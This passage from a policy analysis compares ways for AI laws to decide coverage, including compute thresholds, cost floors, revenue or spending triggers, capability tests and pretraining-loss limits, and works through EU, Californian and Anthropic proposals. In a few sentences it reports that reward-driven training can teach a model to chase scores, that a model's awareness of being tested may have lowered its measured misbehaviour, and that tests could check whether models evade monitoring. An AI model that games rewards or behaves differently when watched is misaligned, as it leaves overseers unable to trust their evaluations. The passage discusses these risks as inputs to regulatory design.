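| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million | 12 | 10 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | $600,000 | 12 | 12 |

At a cost of $600,000, the rule covers university groups and small start-ups. The figure of twelve developers also greatly understates the caseload at that level, since hundreds of models had probably passed 10^23 by mid-2025. The number of cases would depend mainly on which research paper the regulator preferred.

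Estimates of efficiency also differ in whether they include improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite research estimating that such improvements can have as much effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. An index based only on pretraining would omit these gains and leave the threshold too high.

A high estimate of efficiency gains would hurt small developers most and may help large ones. When the threshold falls, developers already far above it take on no new duties, but their smaller competitors do. Public claims about efficiency from the largest companies are therefore poor evidence for setting the rate unless the regulator can check them. Companies just below the threshold have better information about small runs, but no duty to report it and a reason to keep it private.

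Even with a perfect estimate, this rule would lower the threshold further than most legislators want. A capability that once required $250 million will eventually cost a few thousand dollars, and no regulator can supervise everyone who has that much money. The rule can give governments time to prepare for a particular capability, but the threshold needs a minimum. Once ordinary buyers can afford the capability, governments have to rely on defences against its misuse.

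### Using a dollar amount

A cost floor raises the threshold as computing gets cheaper, without requiring a spending forecast. It works well when new developers enter because of cheaper chips rather than larger budgets. In the earlier boom-and-bust example, a fixed threshold of 10^26 covered seven developers at the peak and eight after prices halved. A $250 million floor would have doubled the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and kept the number at seven.

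A compute threshold tied to a fixed sum of money falls when chip rents rise. If the rent of an H100 rises from $2 to $2.74 an hour, the same money buys 27% fewer operations, and the threshold falls by 27%. A chip shortage could therefore bring a model with no new capability into scope. Averaging prices over a year or two would reduce this effect. The law should also require costs to be calculated from market prices, as the vetoed SB 1047 did, instead of accepting developers' internal figures.

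A cost floor still works against the capability aim, because better methods make a given model cheaper to build.

### The EU dispute over 10^25

For more than a year, European governments and outside experts have been asking the Commission to revise its threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, and other experts supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut their classification.

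These positions differ more than they seem to. France and Germany wanted the threshold to move in a clear direction and had an industrial motive. Support for revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism is compatible with either a higher or a lower threshold, because developers caught unnecessarily could contest their classification. The Act already lets a developer contest the presumption, so a better procedure for doing so might address some of the complaints without changing the threshold.

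The Commission's answer has become less definite over time:

- **July 2025.** It planned to inform member states about updating the threshold at a meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, according to Bertuzzi.
- **February 2026.** An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while setting aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, as described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).
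- **April 2026.** It still had not committed to a change, reported Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Tens of models were expected to cross 10^25 in the following months.

The Commission has therefore agreed that the number needs a review, but has not promised a new one.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is a good argument for raising the 10^25 threshold, since many models above it are now well behind the leaders. But raising it to 10^26, which only three models are publicly known to exceed, would go too far. Most of the 2026 Claude models, including some of the best models in the world, would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have to designate them one at a time.

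Designation depends on the systemic-risk criteria that the Commission put aside in February. If the Commission raises the threshold before it returns to those criteria, efficient frontier models could be exempt from the heavier duties in the meantime. A smaller increase would avoid much of this gap. For example, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would still cover a Claude model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Nesov's estimate.

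### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

The American dispute concerns a lower number. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals written mainly for the federal government. A developer would have duties only if it met both of these conditions:

1. It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

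Anthropic proposed that a government agency review the conditions at least once a year. It also wrote that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and that a capability threshold might then make sense. It did not propose automatically reducing the 10^25 figure, so the rule is discretionary.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

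Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that compliance costs would burden smaller developers most. Better-funded laboratories could absorb those costs and gain an advantage.

Whether the bill would cover start-ups depends on whether it keeps the framework's size condition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". This suggests that the bill includes the condition, but only its text can confirm that. Congress could also drop the condition later. The judgments below assume that the bill does what the framework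 proposes.

On those terms, the objection about start-ups is mostly wrong. A company with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties, however large its models. The research condition is also generous, since $1 billion would pay for forty training runs of 10^25 FLOP at about $25 million each.

The objection has some force in the long run. Any large technology company can afford a $25 million run, so the compute condition would exclude few of them, and coverage would depend almost entirely on the size condition. As the industry grows, more companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue, even if that figure is adjusted for inflation. Some will be software companies that adapt other developers' models. Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP under the EU's way of counting, and a company in Cursor's position could be covered without being a frontier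 laboratory in the usual sense. A company just over the revenue threshold would also have to pay for the same kinds of evaluation as competitors many times its size.

Sacks's hundredfold gap is arithmetically correct, but it measures only the distance from the largest runs. Grok 4 used about fifty times 10^25. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times 10^25, and some of those were at the frontier. The two sides mean different things by "frontier". A threshold at one-tenth of Sacks's 10^27 would be 10^26, which already leaves out most of Anthropic's models.

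Anthropic's proposal would exempt some developers that existing state law covers. A start-up with a model above 10^26 operations has light duties under SB 53 even if it has no revenue, but it would have none under the proposal until it met the size condition. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaked draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress replaced SB 53's duties without keeping any for small frontier developers, a well-funded newcomer could train a very large model without having to report to the government.

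Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The safety advocates who criticised the bill paid much less attention to the threshold, which Sacks attacked as too low, than to what happens to a developer above it. Stanciuc reports complaints that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it too hard to block a dangerous model.

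### When the threshold moves under an existing model

Developers want to know which rules will apply before they pay for a training run, and this is harder when the threshold can move. For example, a European developer with a model at 2 × 10^25 has known since July 2025 that the Commission might raise the threshold, and so has had a reason to put off expensive compliance work in case it proves unnecessary. A decision to keep the threshold at 10^25 for a stated period would be better than an open-ended review.

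When a threshold moves, the figure that applies to a model already on the market should depend on the aim of the rule.

With an efficiency-adjusted threshold, a model should keep the figure that applied when its developer trained it. In the twelve-developer example, the threshold falls from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 operations in two years. If each developer still offers its original model, applying the new figure to those models would bring into scope the five whose training used between 2.8 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations. But those five were trained with the old, less efficient methods and never had the capability that the rule is meant to catch.

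If the threshold is linked to the frontier, existing models should be judged against its current value. After two years of fast growth, the threshold has risen to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so even the leader's original model, at 10^27, falls below it. That is the right result if the aim is to monitor only the leading models. But the old models are still as capable as before, and people may still be using them, so the regulator could keep a light duty, such as incident reporting, until the developer withdraws them.

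If the old threshold still applies to old models, a developer may be tempted to keep training an existing model for years and present each release as a version of a model that predates the change. The law should therefore date a model by its latest substantial training and count all the operations up to that point.

A regulator that corrects a mistaken threshold may have to apply its rules to models already on the market. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations to correct a mistake, the rules would newly cover some existing models that should have been covered from the start. Their developers could still test them, report incidents and protect the parameters from theft. But they could not secure a training run that had already finished, and nobody could recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded. The EU faced a similar problem when its duties for general-purpose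 models began in August 2025, and Article 111 of the AI Act gave developers two years to bring models already on the market into compliance.

A workable compromise for new models is to announce each figure six months in advance and apply it only to training that starts after it takes effect. During those six months, the largest run would double if it grows fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2.4 if efficiency rises sixfold a year. Errors of that size are tolerable because they are small compared with the disagreement over efficiency. Annual gains of 3-fold and 16-fold give thresholds that differ by a factor of 28 after two years.

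## Capability tests and developer size as triggers

A compute threshold can miss a developer that gets frontier results from few operations, no matter how the threshold is updated. A law can avoid this by covering models based on what they can do in tests (a capability-based trigger) or large companies regardless of which models they train (a developer-based trigger).

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

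A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model would help with a specific harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes threat simulations in which novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without. Evaluators then compare the two groups' success rates. Some developers already name the worrying capabilities in advance and link the results to decisions about release. A law could similarly impose duties when a model reaches a specified result.

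Small trials give imprecise estimates. Suppose a law applies to any model that raises the novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points. In a trial with 40 people in each group, four succeed without the model and ten succeed with it, a rise of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the model may give no help or may raise the success rate by three times the legal threshold. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 10 to 20 points. A developer or regulator would need a trial of that size to settle a borderline case, and would have to repeat it for later models.

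Automated tests are cheaper, but their results depend on how much work the evaluator lets the model do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this by giving models different token budgets, which limit how much text they can read and write during a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones", a cyber exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a larger set of narrower cyber tasks, about 8% were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

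The token budget can affect test results enough to change a model's legal classification. AISI estimates that the best current models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, rises from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If a law set its threshold at eight hours, the same model would be exempt when tested with the smaller budget and covered when tested with the larger one. A developer near the threshold would therefore have a reason to prefer the smaller budget.

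A low token budget also understates progress. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first, and newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that tested with the smaller budget would therefore base its timetable on a trend that is too slow.

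The law should require evaluators to raise the token budget until a further increase no longer helps the model solve harder tasks. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. Not every test needs a large budget; on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

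An exemption also requires evidence that a model is below the danger level, which is harder to get as models improve. A strong model may pass every available test, which shows only that its ability exceeds what the tests can measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that suitable tests are becoming scarce and suggests moving towards problems that nobody has solved. Such problems would measure higher levels of ability, but most attacks do not require original research, so failing to solve them would not show that a model is safe.

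The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also warned, in a call for research proposals, that capability evaluations are not on track to do what governments and companies expect of them. Many existing safety commitments take effect only when a model reaches a stated capability, so they depend on accurate tests.

A capability test cannot be a law's only trigger, because someone must have a duty to test before the results are known. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that dangerous properties will probably appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. If legal duties began only once a developer had found such a property, the developer would have a reason not to look for it.

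### Combining many tests into one score

A composite score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index with its linked scale described earlier, avoids dependence on any one test. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that evaluators can estimate a score from any subset of the benchmarks. This is convenient for research, but a law would have to fix the subset, or developers could choose the tests that suited them.

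The score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A legal threshold of 155 would fall inside that interval. The interval is nearly 7 points wide, while on Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.1 scored only 4.7 points above Fable 5. The two versions of the index differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the margin of error can be wider than the gap between successive models.

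A forum commentary, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same increase in ability as one from 170 to 180. Developers also shape their models around benchmarks, and researchers design benchmarks around current models. A regulator can still use the index to rank models or choose some for closer study, but it should be more careful with a rule such as "within ten points of the leader", which assumes that a point represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale.

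A model with greater general ability is also not necessarily more dangerous. A model could score well because it is good at mathematics and office work, while a specialised biology model with a lower score could give more help to someone making a weapon. A composite score therefore suits a rule aimed at the leading models better than one aimed at preventing a particular harm.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

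Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning, is available earlier than either kind of test, and developers can forecast it from smaller runs. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), proposes using this loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. The paper expresses it as log-perplexity, where a lower number means better prediction.

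Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. This range is a forecast of where surprises may come, not a proposed legal limit.

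OpenAI may soon reach that range. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the pre-2026 rate, it would take 17 months to reach 0.70 and 28 to reach 0.68. If the faster rate holds, even the EU's quick amendment procedure could be too slow to add a loss limit in time.

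Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Its main weakness is that it leaves out everything a model learns after the loss is measured. The evidence is that models with nearly equal losses scored very differently on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange.

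| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses cannot be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Within each family, the table shows how much of a difference in capability a loss limit can miss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

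Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may explain part of this. If the similarity is real, a threshold based on loss would have captured little of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Since then, loss has fallen several times faster, but capability scores have not accelerated as much, so a regulator cannot rely on a fixed conversion between the two.

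Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would behave under a limit:

- **Gaming.** A developer could worsen its measured loss by changing the final stage of pretraining or adding another training objective, without weakening the finished model. Customers do not buy low loss, so this would cost almost nothing. Lowering a capability score means selling a worse product or lying about it.
- **Heavier reinforcement learning.** A developer that had reached the limit could start with a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder afterwards. Kaplan considers this riskier, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores instead of the intended goal.

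The evidence for the second objection is preliminary. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models that went through post-training together, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain its lower score. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

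Comparing models from different companies is a more practical difficulty. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second model's loss per token is 23% lower. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this is not hard, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would do it. A regulator would still need a common sample of text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

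Most of these objections are to using high loss as proof that a model is weak. Low loss is much better evidence that a model is strong. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan accepts this, and quotes a statement that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A law could therefore bring a model under review before reinforcement learning if its loss is unusually low, without ever exempting a model because its loss is high. Developers could still game this trigger, so it should supplement another one.

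### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating large developers. Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models trained on extensive and varied data counts toward the threshold. In July 2025, they thought five to ten US firms were developing frontier systems.

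Their argument begins with risks that do not come from any single model but that duties on the company can cover. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method, or hire an employee who sabotages its security systems. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if none exceeds a compute threshold. A company might also own a very capable general model and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data, which together create a risk that neither creates alone.

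They compare this with financial regulation. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. US law can instead approve a drug as a product, because the drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. A frontier developer is more like the bank because it keeps changing its models and the software around them.

Company-level rules also remove the need to decide when an altered model counts as new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its models, and report major decisions between those dates. Cursor would then have one continuing duty to report as it repeatedly trains Composer, rather than a dispute over whether each version is a new model.

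Under a spending trigger, companies would have to decide whether general cloud costs, or the salaries of engineers who work on both products and research, count towards the $1 billion. Similar disputes arise over which operations count towards a compute threshold, but accountants have more experience classifying costs, and borderline costs matter less for a company spending $10 billion.

Developers might also split their spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one, and that a regulator would easily notice such a scheme among so few firms. This is convincing for the largest developers but less so for joint ventures, where two independent companies might each pay for half of a model.

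Small developers are a more serious problem. A company with a $200 million research budget could train a dangerous model and remain exempt, because a developer's budget is a poor guide to what one efficient training run can produce. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their rule may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest separate rules if only a few firms are involved, and investment in defences if there are many.

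For a new company that trains models before it sells them, planned spending is a much better trigger than past revenue because it takes effect sooner. Suppose a company starts in March 2027 with $3 billion from investors, earns no revenue that year and earns $700 million in 2028. A revenue test like SB 53's, which looks at the previous calendar year, would count it as large from January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it in 2027, as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion that year.

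Developer size could also be measured by **total compute held**. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, $1 billion would rent about 50,000 chips for a year. A trigger set at 50,000 chips would count all the chips a developer owns or controls through long leases, including those it uses for experiments. It would cover a company that trains small models but has enough hardware for extensive research. The law would have to exclude chips that a cloud company rents to others and convert different types of chip into a common unit.

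### What happens when spending changes

A developer-based trigger can change a company's status even when its models stay the same. The table shows two hypothetical developers. In a slowdown, the larger one loses a quarter of its revenue and cuts its research spending by 40%, but keeps its chips. In an overshoot, the smaller one doubles its revenue, research spending and chips.

| Developer and date | Revenue (line: $500 million) | Research spending (line: $1 billion) | Chips held (line: 50,000) |
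|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, before slowdown | $600 million: covered | $1.2 billion: covered | 60,000: covered |
| Larger, after slowdown | $450 million: exempt | $720 million: exempt | 60,000: covered |
| Smaller, before overshoot | $300 million: exempt | $600 million: exempt | 30,000: exempt |
| Smaller, after overshoot | $600 million: covered | $1.2 billion: covered | 60,000: covered |

The larger company becomes exempt under both money-based triggers while it still has its models and hardware, and it may have fewer staff to look after them. A company short of money may also cut security and testing first, because they bring in no revenue. The law could prevent this premature exemption by keeping a developer covered until it had been below the threshold for several years, or until tests showed that its models no longer needed the safeguards.

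Revenue can hold up when investment falls, since customers may keep paying for existing models after investors stop funding new ones. In that case a revenue trigger continues to cover the same companies, while a research-spending trigger stops covering those whose spending drops below it. Revenue also rises when a company sells more of the same model. That increase may not reflect greater capability, although wider use does mean that a failure could affect more people.

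In an overshoot, research budgets grow and more firms pass $1 billion. In an industry like the twelve-developer example, every doubling of budgets adds one covered company. But budgets grow more slowly than compute, because cheaper chips let developers buy more operations with the same money. A spending threshold therefore becomes outdated more slowly than a compute threshold, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that legislators would have to amend it less often.

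The same feature is a problem after a boom. If surplus data centres halve the price of compute, a company spending $900 million can run twice as many experiments and remain exempt. A trigger based on chips held would capture some of that activity, but only if the company bought the chips or leased them for long enough to count.

**Capability scores** do not depend directly on money. In the earlier stress test, the efficient developer's effective compute rose 61-fold over two years of slow growth, while its training runs stayed below 10^26. The developer would have triggered a capability test when its model reached the chosen level. This is the strongest reason to include such tests in a law meant to remain effective during a slowdown.

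The weakness of capability tests is that a fixed threshold covers more developers as methods spread. If a regulator had set the threshold at o3's score of 149, it would have been about 30 points behind the leader by late 2026, when Anthropic's strongest released model scored 179.4, and it would have covered much cheaper models. That may be right if the aim is to regulate capability, but the regulator would face the same growing caseload as with an efficiency-adjusted threshold.

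Cheap compute after an overshoot can also make capability tests outdated. If the price of running a model halves, an attacker can afford twice as many tokens for the same money, and a test that still stops at 50 million tokens understates what the attacker can do. The regulator should therefore tie the minimum test budget to what a plausible attacker could spend, and update it when prices change.

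### Combining the triggers

Because a capability test needs someone with a duty to carry it out, compute or company size can decide who must notify the regulator, and tests can decide what happens next. The way a law joins its conditions matters a great deal:

**both conditions: compute above the line AND company above the size line**

**either condition: compute above the line OR company above the size line**

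Anthropic's framework requires both a large developer and a large model, which protects small companies but exempts a small developer with a large model. Requiring either condition would cover that developer, as well as a large company whose best models use little compute. Such companies may become common. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

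The broader rule is suitable when notification costs little, but it would be excessive if every covered company immediately had to pay for audits and delay its release. This applies Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures should trigger only light duties.

A law can also regulate a whole company because of one model it has trained. In one variant that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, a developer that has trained a single model with 10^26 operations would have duties that apply to all its risky activities. This would cover incidents involving a large developer's smaller models, which SB 53 leaves out, but it would still miss a developer that had never reached the threshold.

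Kaplan's proposal for pacing AI development uses four measures. Loss would remain an early warning. A composite score would measure general ability after training, separate tests would check whether models can evade monitoring, and developers would track how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working at the companies would verify the results on unreleased models. A law could use the same measures for review, but if each were a separate trigger, developers would have four thresholds to dispute.

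### One model from notification to duties

Suppose a company with $80 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget plans a model that will take 4 × 10^25 operations in total. Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, the training run costs about $100 million. California's law would not apply, and neither would Anthropic's proposal or Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, but the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

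Under a combined design, the law requires notification for any planned run above 10^25 operations or any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The case then goes as follows:

1. **Before training.** The company notifies the regulator because of the planned compute. It must protect the model's parameters and keep records, but needs no permission to start.
2. **After pretraining.** It reports the model's loss on a common sample. The loss is ordinary, so the regulator does not bring any tests forward. The result does not exempt the model.
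3. **After reinforcement learning.** Evaluators test the model with realistic tools at its highest effort setting. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it reliably completes two-hour cyber tasks. With 50 million, it completes 14-hour tasks.
4. **Classification.** The law sets its line at eight hours, using a budget at which results have levelled off. The evaluators confirm that a larger budget makes little difference, so the model is above the line.
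5. **Duties.** The company must add safeguards against cyber misuse, report incidents and obtain an outside review before release. If the results had levelled off at three hours, it could have dropped the early precautions.

The tests would be cheap compared with training. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, five attempts at each of 100 tasks with the larger budget would cost at most $125,000, or about 0.1% of the training cost. Stopping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens would save nearly all of that money but misclassify the model. Trials with human volunteers would cost more, so the regulator could reserve them for models that did well in automated tests.

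The same company might reach the same ability with 8 × 10^24 operations. It would not have to notify anyone, so the process above would never begin. The regulator could partly correct this by running a composite benchmark on models after release and designating unusually strong ones, much as the EU can under Annex XIII. But the regulator would still miss a model that the company used only internally, unless an employee or outside researcher reported it.

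A slowdown would not remove the covered model from the system, because the model's original compute total would stay the same even if the company's budget fell by half. The test result would still determine the safeguards. In an overshoot, more companies would have to notify the regulator, but those with harmless models could leave the system after testing. The design would fail if the regulator had too few testers to do this.

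Developers also need to know the criteria in advance. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Such discretion lets officials respond to a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, but a company cannot design a model to meet a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike.

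California will have to make related choices as it implements SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. It also argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. A broader rule would require more of that capacity, because it would cover more small developers, whose exemptions depend on timely tests. The state's own November recommendations for "all AI companies" would make this capacity even more important.

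Until enough testers are available, the law needs a default rule for models waiting to be tested. It could reasonably require developers to restrict access to a model's parameters and report incidents until testing ends, since these precautions cost little. But a small company could run out of money if it is barred from releasing its model while it waits. For such companies, the regulator could set a deadline by which it must either test the model or allow its release, with incident reporting still required.
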